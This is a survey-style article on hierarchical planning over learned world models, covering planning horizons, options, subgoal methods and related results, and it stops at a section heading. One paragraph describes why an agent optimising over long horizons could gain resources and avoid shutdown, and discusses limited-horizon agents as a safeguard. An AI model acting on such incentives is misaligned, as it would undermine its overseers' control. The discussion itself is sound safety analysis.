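# Hierarchical planning over abstract world-model states, and whether its horizon can be limited

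## Planning with a world model, and what "horizon" can mean

In hierarchical planning, an artificial agent chooses its actions at several timescales at once. An upper level picks a few long steps, lower levels break each one into shorter steps, and the lowest level issues commands that a motor or a computer can carry out. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement-learning work in the field, illustrates this with a person who moves muscles every few milliseconds while also choosing lunch and the next step of a career. Depending on the design, a long step may be an option (a course of action with its own stopping rule), a subgoal (a target state that one level hands to the level below) or, in a hierarchical joint-embedding predictive architecture, a jump between coarse predicted states. Hierarchical systems that plan with a learned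 model extend a simpler system that has only one level.

### The planning loop

That machine needs a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea back to him and adds that any such model must compress the physical world, since no computer can reproduce it in full. In many current systems, an encoder, itself a neural network, does much of this compression by turning a camera image into a vector of numbers called the latent state. The world model then predicts the next latent state without generating an image.

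In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues (2025) planned this way with a table-top robot arm. Their planner encodes the current camera frame and a picture of the goal. It then draws a batch of random action sequences of a fixed length and runs each one through the world model, which predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its last predicted state and the encoded goal picture, keeps the best few, and draws a new batch that resembles them. It repeats this for several rounds, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. The arm executes only the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again with a new camera frame.

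In receding-horizon planning, which control engineers also call model-predictive control, a planner plans a fixed distance ahead, executes the first part of the plan, and then plans again from the new state. This takes a lot of computation. The planner in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) tries 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 imagined futures per plan.

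Not every agent has a goal picture. Where it collects rewards instead, the planner can add up the predicted rewards along the rollout, but then whatever happens after the last predicted step counts for nothing. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) uses the word "myopic" for the plans that result. The usual repair is a terminal value: an estimate, added at the end of a plan, of everything that would follow it. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, score a plan of H actions by the expected value of

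$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(z_h,a_h)\;+\;\gamma^{H}Q(z_H,a_H)$$

Here z is the latent state, a the action, R the predicted reward, and γ a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The sum covers H steps, and Q, a terminal value the agent learns from experience, covers all the time after them. Hatch and Boots (2021) conclude in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* that if the value estimate is accurate, a planner with a short rollout in effect reasons over an infinite horizon. Planners with goal pictures can also use a learned terminal value. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares conventional planners under two scores, plain distance to the goal and a learned value of the final state.

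### Where a single level gets stuck

A flat planner, which plans at a single level, works well when the goal is a short, direct movement away. It fails on longer tasks in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

Prediction errors compound because each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, including its errors. If each step increased the inherited error by 10%, the error would be almost seven times as large after 20 steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, compared two models on robot video. One took up to 16 small steps to predict two seconds ahead, and the other took a single large step. The small-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single-step model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

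The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. With 4 actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ sequences, about 10¹². A computer that checked a million of them a second would need almost two weeks, and adding a 21st step would increase that to about seven weeks. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) includes a similarly exponential bound of T²Aᵂ on the experience an agent needs, where T is the length of an episode, A the number of actions, and W the number of steps the agent must look ahead to act optimally. Sampling methods such as the cross-entropy method avoid checking every sequence, but they cover a smaller share of the possibilities as plans get longer.

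The planner's score, distance to the goal, is a poor guide wherever the agent must first move away from the goal. Moving a cup is one such case, because the hand has to leave the destination to fetch the cup. *V-JEPA 2* handled pick-and-place only with two extra pictures, one of the grasp and one of the cup near its destination, and a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 time steps for the three targets. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gave a flat planner of the same type only the final picture, and the planner failed in every trial. Adding one hand-made picture of the grasp raised its success rate to 80%, so the world model could predict the necessary movements but the search had not found them. The way planners compute the distance makes this worse. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the raw score is an average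 of squared differences over 256 image patches, each with 1,280 numbers, and a patch of bare table counts as much as the patch with the cup. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also found that point-by-point distances give weak guidance far from the goal.

Compounding error, the usual explanation for planning failures, may matter less than assumed for robot arms over a few dozen steps. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) let planners look five control steps ahead in simulated tasks that take an expert 16 to 53. The models reliably ranked the expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away, and a predictor 81 times larger did not extend that range. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty, where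 the learned model reached 40%. Rollouts long enough to reach the target restored a reliable ranking but took more computation. These tests used frozen general-purpose visual encoders, so a latent space learned together with the planning objective, as in TD-MPC2, might behave differently.

Bringing the target closer helped most in those experiments. Using a subgoal picture five steps ahead raised success from 30% to 76%. However, the pictures came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, and a hierarchical planner has to produce its own subgoals.

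### Longer steps and coarser states

"Abstraction" here means two different changes. Abstraction in time makes each step longer, such as "cross the old town" instead of "put the left foot forward". Klissarov and colleagues point out that a model with longer steps needs fewer predictions to cover the same period, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. Abstraction in state drops details, so the model might record that the walker is in the old town but not which paving stone they are standing on.

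Longer steps usually come with more abstract states, because nobody can predict details as fine as a paving stone half an hour ahead, but a model can have one without the other. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses long steps at its upper level but the same latent space at both levels. It lists this as a limitation, since longer tasks may need coarser states at the upper level. In TD-MPC2, by contrast, the model advances one ordinary step at a time, but its latent state can lose a great deal of detail. Hansen and colleagues train that state to predict rewards and values, not to reproduce the observation.

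### Five quantities under one word

The section *Planning Horizon* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines the term as how far ahead in time an agent plans. This definition is clear enough for a single planner that counts in a single unit, but when there are several levels, it combines quantities that a designer would set separately.

For example, a person might walk 6 kilometres across a city in 8,000 footsteps, at two a second. One footstep is the primitive step, the shortest unit in which the walker acts. The walker plans at three levels: footsteps (level 1), streets (level 2) and districts (level 3). A level's planning depth, H, is the number of steps the walker plans ahead at that level. Its step length is the number of primitive steps that one of those steps covers. Multiplying the two gives the level's reach, the stretch of real time that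 its plan covers.

| | Planning depth (H) | Step length, in footsteps | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, districts | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 footsteps, 67 minutes |
| Level 2, streets | 20 | 100 | 2,000 footsteps, 17 minutes |
| Level 1, footsteps | 100 | 1 | 100 footsteps, 50 seconds |

If each district has four ways onward, the top level has 256 routes to compare. A flat planner that chose among four directions at every footstep would face 4⁸⁰⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 4,817 digits. Even at level 1, the possible sequences of 100 footsteps are too many to enumerate, but a crude search is enough because the next corner is visible and every step towards it shortens the distance.

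Two more quantities apply to the walker as a whole. The objective horizon is how far into the future the agent's objective counts outcomes. Suppose the walker is on the way to a dinner and cares how the next 12 hours go, which is 86,400 primitive steps. The run budget is how many primitive steps the agent may take before something stops it. Say a friend with a car ends the walk after 75 minutes, at footstep 9,000.

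Reach is calculated by multiplication, but otherwise none of these numbers determines another. The smallest depth in the table goes with the longest reach. A walker who plans only to the next corner can still pursue an objective that covers the whole evening if a signpost there shows the minutes left to the restaurant. The signpost provides a terminal value, so the reach is 100 while the objective horizon is 86,400. A walker might also imagine all 8,000 footsteps but care only about staying dry for the first minute, in which case nothing after footstep 120 affects the objective. A small run budget doesn't shorten the objective horizon either. With ten footsteps left, the walker can still post a letter, which is worth doing if the objective includes next week.

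These quantities also differ in real planners. The five-step planner that Alrasheed and colleagues tested executes two environment actions per control step and may act for 100 control steps, so it has a reach of 10 and a run budget of 200. On the hardest setting of Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the flat planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* has a depth of 15, a step length of 5, a reach of 75 and a run budget of 125. It also reduces its depth when the remaining budget is too small for a full-depth plan, so a designer can deliberately make one of these quantities depend on another.

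Quoting a result without these numbers can mislead readers. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of a published world model, evaluated three versions of the model on nearer and farther goals. Success ranged from 12% to 54% under one step budget and from 14% to 80% under another. The two versions with the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions on the farther goal.

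In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separated two of the meanings. They distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem and corresponds to the objective horizon, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the algorithm. They express both as discount factors, where γ corresponds to about 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 amounts to roughly 100 steps. On 1,000 small random problems, with models estimated from limited data, a planning horizon shorter than the evaluation horizon often produced better plans, as judged over the evaluation horizon. The best planning horizon grew longer as the amount of data increased. They explain this as overfitting. With a longer planning horizon, more policies are optimal for some version of the world, and planning with a poor model then selects the wrong one.

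Safety is another reason to limit horizons. An agent that optimises over ten years has reason to use the first year to gain money, access or allies, because these help with almost any later aim. It also has reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do nothing more for its objective once stopped. If only the next hour counts, most of that reason disappears, though some remains, since influence gained in the first ten minutes may help in the other fifty. Proposals for limited-horizon agents rest on the hope that a system can still be useful under such a limit. However, this argument concerns the objective horizon, while the number a designer can most easily set in a planner is the planning depth. A small depth can still cover a long time, as when the walker's top level crosses the whole city with a depth of 4.

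## Options: actions that last many steps

The walker's streets and districts had fixed lengths in footsteps. Most courses of action instead last until the job is done, and how long that takes depends on the world. Crossing a road, for example, takes longer in traffic. Options let a planner choose among such actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced them in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as a small extension of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Theorists still use their definition, with minor changes.

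### The definition

An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs. The termination function β gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in a given state. For an option that opens a door, I contains the states in which there is a door, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β is 1 once the door is open.

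To run an option, the agent draws an action from π, observes the new state, and stops with the probability β gives for that state. If it doesn't stop, it draws another action. When the option ends, the agent picks a new one whose initiation set contains the current state. It picks using a policy over options, which is the upper level of the hierarchy. A primitive action is also an option, with β equal to 1 everywhere, so it lasts one step. A planner can therefore choose between "turn left" and "walk to the station" in a single comparison.

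An option is Markov if π and β depend only on the current state. A Markov option can't time out, because the current state doesn't include how long the option has been running. A time limit requires a semi-Markov option, whose policy and termination function may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. The definition also lets options select other options, so a hierarchy can have more than two levels. An option that selects others can be semi-Markov even when all the options beneath it are Markov.

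### From one decision to the next

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Each action takes one time step, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. An agent that chooses among options decides at irregular intervals, perhaps 3 steps apart and then 40. The decision points alone form a semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, in which a choice leads to a random next state after a random delay. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each of which runs to its end, is an SMDP.

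The Markov property usually fails between decision points. A robot hand halfway to a table may be on its way to pick up a cup or to put one down. To predict its next movement, an observer needs to know which option is running as well as the state of the hand. The theorem avoids this problem because it applies only to the moments when one option has ended and the next has not begun.

To plan at those moments, the agent needs an option model, which predicts an option's result from the state in which it starts. If the option lasts k steps, where k is random, the model has two parts:

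$$r(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k\right],\qquad p(s'\mid s,o)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\Pr(s',k)$$

The first is the discounted reward the agent can expect while the option runs. The second combines where the option ends with how long it takes. In it, Pr(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in state s′ after exactly k steps. Suppose γ is 0.99, and an option for crossing a road takes 10 steps with probability 0.8 and 30 steps, because of traffic, with probability 0.2. The model's entry for the far side of the road is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.87. The agent is certain to get across, so the missing 0.13 is due entirely to discounting for the delay.

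The value of a state, when the agent may choose only from a set of options O, then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one state through the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V_O^*(s)=\max_{o}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma^{k}\,V_O^*(s')\,\right]$$

Here r is the discounted reward collected during the option, s′ is the state in which the option ends, and k is its duration in steps. With primitive actions k is always 1, and the equation becomes the ordinary one. The equation leaves out the states between s and s′, so the planner makes one prediction whether the option lasts 3 steps or 3,000. The plan's reach in steps also becomes an average. Four options that last an average of 2,000 footsteps each cover about 8,000 footsteps, but a particular walk may take far more.

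Value iteration, one of the simplest planning methods, starts with a guess at every state's value and makes repeated passes through the states, called sweeps, replacing each guess with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Sutton and colleagues applied it to a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move goes in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. They supplied eight options, two per room, each of which takes the agent to one of the room's exits, along with accurate models of the options. With primitive actions, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, and most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, the planner had a complete optimal policy after two sweeps.

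That test favoured options because the goal was itself a hallway. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed the primitive actions. Its first two sweeps advanced cell by cell, and once they reached a hallway, planning continued room by room. By the fourth sweep the values were close to correct everywhere.

An agent restricted to a set of options may do worse than one that uses primitive actions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. But if the option models are correct, an agent that plans with options is guaranteed to achieve the value it planned for. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planners that simplify the state, which can miss their planned value even when their models are correct.

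Extra options can also slow a planner down, since it has more choices to compare in each state. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) treats the choice of options as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find those that let value iteration converge in the fewest sweeps when added to the primitive actions. The paper also cautions that options that help an agent learn may not help it plan.

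### Discounting across levels

The factor γᵏ in the Bellman equation explains much of the speed-up. In each sweep, the planner multiplies its old value estimates, and with them their errors, by γᵏ. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every option lasts at least 10 steps. With primitive actions, a sweep is guaranteed to shrink the largest error to at most 0.99 of its size. With the options, the factor is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. To cut the error a hundredfold, the planner needs about

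$$\frac{\ln 100}{-\ln 0.99}\approx 458\ \text{sweeps with primitive actions,}\qquad \frac{\ln 100}{-10\,\ln 0.99}\approx 46\ \text{with options.}$$

The guarantee of 46 sweeps holds only if all the options are long. If the planner keeps even one primitive action for the last few steps to the goal, the guaranteed factor can return to 0.99, although actual progress may be much faster, as it was in the four rooms. The 46 sweeps also lead to the best value achievable with those options, which may be lower than the best value overall. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) explains that longer options speed up convergence, while shorter ones generally yield better solutions. It proposes acting with long options while learning the values of shorter ones.

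Options that last 10 steps make planning ten times faster, but the agent's objective horizon stays at about 100 primitive steps. A discount of 0.904 per decision corresponds to roughly 10 decisions, each lasting 10 steps. A bound in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) leads to the same result. The largest possible value is the most reward one option can collect, divided by 1 − γᴰ, where D is the minimum expected duration of an option. If every option lasts exactly 10 steps and each step gives a reward of at most 1, an option can collect at most 9.56 in discounted reward. Dividing that by 1 − 0.904 (0.0956 before rounding) gives 100, which is also the maximum for an agent without options.

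If the upper level instead applies the 0.99 discount factor once per decision, its objective horizon is about 100 decisions, or about 1,000 steps when each decision lasts 10 steps. A third level whose decisions each last 100 steps would have a horizon of about 10,000 steps.

| | Primitive steps per decision | Objective horizon at 0.99 per decision | Weight on a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
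| Level 3 | 100 | 10,000 steps | 90% |
| Level 2 | 10 | 1,000 steps | 37% |
| Level 1 | 1 | 100 steps | 0.004% |

If all three levels discounted in primitive time, each would have a horizon of about 100 steps and give the distant reward a weight of 0.004%. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 per step of each level might believe that the whole agent has the same short horizon, but the top level's horizon is a hundred times longer than the bottom level's. The objective horizon depends on both the discount factor and the unit of time it applies to. The 1999 equations keep that unit fixed by tracking the duration k.

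Some option methods don't discount. In the average-reward setting, the agent maximises its reward per step over an unlimited run, so its objective horizon is infinite. Duration still matters, because otherwise the agent would prefer an option that earns 10 in 100 steps to one that earns 5 in 10. The learning rule in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) takes an option's reward and subtracts what the agent would earn at its average rate over the option's expected length. If that rate is 0.3 per step, the first option scores −20 and the second +2. The rule also divides each update to an option's value by the option's expected length. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) gives proofs about how quickly agents learn in this setting, whether they update an option's value only when it ends or after every action.

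### Interrupting an option

An agent that has computed the values of its options can drop an option before it ends. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o from state s, and V(s) the value of choosing again from s. At every step, the agent can compare the two and switch if Q(s, o) is less than V(s).

Sutton and colleagues' interruption theorem compares a policy that runs its options to the end with one that makes the same choices but may cut an option short wherever Q(s, o) < V(s). They prove that the interrupting policy has at least as high a value in every state, and a strictly higher value in any state from which an interruption has some chance of happening. The proof first shows that interrupting one option and then returning to the old policy is no worse than following the old policy throughout, then applies the same step to each later option in turn.

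In one example, an agent crosses an open plane using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. The best route that visits every landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, which reduces the trip to 474 steps. The best possible route with primitive actions takes 425. In a second example, an agent moves a weight from rest at one point to rest at another, using one option that stops halfway and another that covers the second half. If both options run to the end, the move takes more than 200 steps because the weight has to nearly stop in the middle. Interruption reduces this to 121.

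Interruption resembles receding-horizon planning. In the extreme case, an agent might reconsider at every step and never follow an option for longer than one step. The options would still extend how far ahead it plans, because it would base each choice on values computed with models that predict many steps ahead. How often an agent switches options is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead it plans.

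The theorem assumes that the values are correct and that the agent switches only where its own objective favours switching, so its guarantee does not cover a stop that someone else forces on the agent. It also does not account for the computation needed to decide whether to switch.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) subtracts a deliberation cost, η, from the agent's reward each time it switches options, but not when it continues one. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), so the deliberation cost averages (1 − γκ)η per step. With γ at 0.99, this average is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9. In training, the agent learns to stop an option only where switching would gain more than η. This margin also guards against needless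 switches caused by small errors in the estimated values. Harb and colleagues report better performance in Atari games with the deliberation cost.

Their formula also lets the deliberation cost have its own discount factor. An agent could then have two objective horizons at once, a long one for rewards and a short one for deliberation cost.

### Options without an end

A deliberation cost by itself favors longer options, and it is lowest for an option that never stops. The definition of an option permits this, since setting β to 0 in every state gives a valid option that runs forever. Sutton and colleagues mention nonterminating options when they discuss how agents learn models. The simplest method updates an option's model only after the option ends, so it can't learn anything about a nonterminating option. For Markov options, Sutton and colleagues offer an alternative that learns from fragments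 of a run.

An option that never ends has no end state, so its model in the Bellman equation consists entirely of expected reward. A planner that compares several such options is comparing complete futures, so its reach is unlimited even at the minimum planning depth of one option. In episodic tasks, the end of the episode also ends the option, but that limit comes from the task.

Theorists usually add an assumption to rule out endless options. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, require "admissible" options, which end in finite time with probability 1 and leave the agent in a state where it can start another. The 2017 work on off-policy termination likewise assumes that options end eventually. Neither condition limits how long an option can last. An option that stops with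 probability 0.001 at each step is certain to end and lasts 1,000 steps on average, but about one run in 150 lasts more than 5,000. The assumption that gave 46 sweeps doesn't limit duration either, because it sets a minimum rather than a maximum.

In theory, longer options also make learning easier. Drappo and colleagues study episodes of fixed length and show that the number of decisions per episode is roughly the episode's length divided by the average duration of an option. An episode of 1,000 steps with options that average 50 steps has about 20 decisions. Their upper bound on regret, the total value an agent loses while it learns, falls as the number of decisions falls. Another part of the bound grows with the length and variability of the options, so lengthening them helps only up to a point.

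For options that the agent has to learn, the same researchers do impose a maximum length. Each option becomes a small task with a fixed number of steps, no greater than the length of the episode. They also assume that the best behaviour within each small task is the best behaviour for the whole task in that region. This assumption is demanding because an option trained on its own gets no information about what happens after it ends.

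### Where options come from

Programmers can write options by hand, as in the four rooms, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to find its own. Klissarov and colleagues sort methods for finding options by whether the agent learns from its own experience, recorded data, or a foundation model such as a large language model. They point out that finding options takes computation and sometimes extra experience, so it is worthwhile only if the agent reuses them enough.

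A common way to create options is to give the agent a subtask, such as reaching a doorway that many routes pass through, and turn the solution into an option. Subgoal-setting planners also rely on policies that aim at a chosen target state. The option-critic method, which Harb and colleagues built on, adjusts the options' policies and termination functions directly to increase reward on the main task, without using subtasks.

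Options trained this way can collapse back to a single level, either because one option takes over the whole task or because the agent switches options at every step. In *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe both as typical failures and counter them by rewarding variety among the options. They also apply options to language models, where an option stands for a stretch of reasoning that the model carries out without writing it down.

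Subtasks have a different weakness in that they often ignore the main task's reward. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two rooms joined by a hallway. The goal, worth +1, is in the second room, and a patch of floor between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1 per step. An option that takes the shortest path to the hallway walks through the patch, while one that also counts the reward along the way goes around it. With accurate models of both options, planning with the detour option was much faster than planning with primitive actions alone. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower, because the planner had to consider that option in every state even though it was rarely part of a good route.

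A reward-respecting subtask therefore keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for stopping in a particular kind of state. The agent describes each state by a list of features, such as "in the hallway", and estimates the state's value, v̂(s), by giving each feature a weight and adding up the results. For feature i, the payoff for stopping in state s is

$$z^{i}(s)=\hat v(s)+(\bar w^{i}-w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

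where xᵢ(s) is how strongly the feature is present, wᵢ its current weight, and w̄ⁱ one of the highest weights it has had. The bonus prepares the agent for times when the feature matters more than it does now. Being near a charger, for instance, is worth little with a full battery and a great deal with an empty one. An agent that has already learned the option "get to the charger, cheaply" can use it as soon as the weight rises. If a feature's weight never changes, the subtask is of no use for planning.

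The learned option stops where the expected return from stopping is higher than from continuing, so training, rather than the designer, determines how long it lasts. Discounting discourages long delays, since a bonus 500 steps away is worth less than 1% of its full value at γ = 0.99, but it sets no maximum duration. The return from stopping also includes v̂(s) as a terminal value, so even a five-step option is trained on an objective that extends as far as the main task's.

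Sutton and colleagues arrange the process as a sequence: pose a subtask, solve it to get an option, learn a model of the option, and plan with the model. In an August 2025 talk, Sutton presented a larger design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), in which the agent repeats this sequence throughout its life. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of the talk by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes an additional first step in which the agent itself constructs the feature for the next subtask. The agent would thus continually produce new abstractions in state and time while all its components keep learning.

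Sutton leaves this to the agent because he thinks the world is too large for designers to work out the right abstractions in advance. In a lecture at MIT, he said, "You have to be able to get more complex [at runtime]," according to the student newspaper The Tech (2026). OaK remains a research programme. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, which they discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

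The published outline of OaK doesn't limit how many rounds of option creation an agent goes through or how long the resulting options last. It also doesn't mention options that call other options, but the 1999 framework allows them. An agent that keeps adding options could therefore create new ones that call old ones, and end up with more levels of hierarchy than its designers gave it.

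## Subgoals: an upper level that sets targets

An upper level that sets subgoals chooses only a target state, such as standing on platform 2 of a station, and the lower level works out how to reach it. A single lower-level policy, π(a | s, g), takes the target g as an extra input and so serves every target, whereas each option needs its own policy.

A subgoal still fits the definition of an option, because it can start in any state, follows the policy π(a | s, g), and stops when its time runs out. But it specifies only a target, without the prediction of the result that comes with an option, so the upper level can keep setting platform 2 as the target even if that platform is closed.

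In most of the systems in this section, the upper level is a neural network that outputs a subgoal directly, and the system doesn't search through possible futures when it acts. The upper level accounts for future outcomes through values it learned in training.

### Managers and workers

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning in 1992. As Klissarov and colleagues summarise it, managers set subgoals to maximise the environment's reward, and workers use ordinary reinforcement learning to reach them. The scheme allows many levels, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) adds that states become more abstract at higher levels. Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide the environment's reward completely from the lower levels, so that a worker would gain nothing by ignoring a bad subgoal.

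Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level version, FuN, that plays Atari games. Its manager encodes the screen as a latent state and outputs a direction in that latent space, meaning "change the state this way" rather than "get to this point". The manager issues a new direction at every step, and the worker acts on the sum of the last ten, so its instructions change smoothly. For following them, the worker earns a bonus of

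$$r^{I}_t=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\left(s_t-s_{t-i},\;g_{t-i}\right),\qquad c=10$$

Here g is a direction the manager set earlier, and s is the manager's latent state. The cosine is 1 if the state has since moved exactly in that direction and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's workers, this worker also receives the game's reward. A worker trained on the bonus alone did worse.

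FuN cleared the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, in under 200 million training steps, while a flat network needed more than 300 million. The manager's discount was 0.999 and the flat network's was 0.99, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of a longer objective horizon. On other games, Vezhnevets and colleagues tried discounts of 0.95 and 0.99 for both the manager and the flat network. FuN did clearly better on Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar and Gravitar, and the flat network did better on Seaquest and Breakout.

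A learned latent space means little early in training, and neither do rewards computed in it. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set targets in the raw state. Their system, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged "ant". Every c steps, the upper level requests a change in the position of the body and limbs. The lower level's reward is minus the distance that remains:

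$$r_t=-\left\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\right\rVert$$

After each step, HIRO recalculates the requested change so that the target stays in place. The ant reached the end of a U-shaped maze in 99% of trials. It succeeded in 92% of trials when it had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. The researchers' approximation of FuN failed at all three tasks. However, HIRO received exact coordinates, which a robot with only a camera would not have.

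Training the two levels together also makes the upper level's old experience misleading, because the same subgoal leads to different results as the worker improves. To correct for this, HIRO compares ten candidate subgoals for each stored stretch of behaviour and keeps the one that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), which rewrites experience as if the lower level had reached its target. If the upper level set state A as the target and the agent ended up in state B, HAC records B as the target. Each level can then learn as though the levels below it were already perfect, which lets all of them train at once. Every level above the lowest passes down a complete target state. The level below gets at most H attempts to reach it,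 and receives −1 for each attempt that falls short and 0 for the one that succeeds. H was 10 with three levels and usually 20 to 30 with two. Three levels performed better than two in every task, and two performed better than one.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, which avoids outdated experience by training both levels on fresh rollouts imagined with a world model. Director encodes camera images into a latent state of 1,024 numbers. That is too many for a manager to choose well, so another network compresses latent states into codes of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. Every 8 steps, the manager picks one of the roughly 17 million codes, and the network expands it into a full latent state. The worker's only reward is its similarity to that state. The world model can turn latent states back into images, so people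 can look at the subgoals. In a maze, the images show a coloured wall for the worker to walk to, while in Pong they show only a higher score.

### Why subgoals help with noisy values

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) trains both levels from a single value function, V(s, g), which estimates how easily an agent can get from state s to goal g. The upper level learns to propose a state k steps ahead with a high value for reaching the final goal, and passes a compressed description of it to the lower level. The lower level learns to choose actions with a high value for reaching that state. This division helps even though both levels use the same estimates.

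The researchers explain it with an agent on a line. The goal is T steps to the right, and the true value of a position is minus its distance from the goal. After a step to the right, the agent is always 2 steps closer than it would be after a step to the left. But the error in the estimated values is proportional to the distance, so for a distant goal it hides this difference. If σ is the relative size of the error and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, a flat policy picks the wrong direction with probability

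$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

while the probability for the two-level policy is at most

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right)+\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right)$$

With σ at 10% and a goal 100 steps away, the flat policy goes the wrong way 44% of the time, little better than chance. Subgoals 10 steps away reduce this to at most 16%. The upper level compares positions far enough apart for their values to differ noticeably, and the lower level only needs values for a nearby target, where the errors are small. If k is 1 or 100, one level must solve the whole problem, and the bound rises back to 44%.

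### The exploration finding

A year after HIRO, some of the same researchers tested the usual explanations for why such systems work, using locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks. Their paper, *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019), attributed most of the benefit to better exploration. An agent that pursues one target for several steps travels further than one that makes a new random choice at every step, so it finds rewards sooner. Flat agents with exploration methods modelled on hierarchy did about as well as the hierarchical ones.

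Later results support part of this. Director's manager gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and without it Director could not learn its ant maze. Giving the worker the bonus as well made performance worse, because the robot's legs moved too chaotically. A flat agent with its own exploration bonus kept flipping the robot over and failed in the larger mazes, all of which Director solved. So exploration mattered a great deal, but in the ant maze it had to happen at the level of subgoals.

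The 2019 finding is about agents that learn by trial and error, so it doesn't easily explain the results of HIQL, which learns from a fixed set of recordings and never explores. Park and colleagues report that HIQL clearly outperformed earlier methods of the same kind, especially on long tasks. A planner that searches an already trained world model also doesn't need to discover rewards by acting, so any benefit it gets from hierarchy must come from something else, such as the nearer targets that helped in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests.

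### How long an upper-level step lasts

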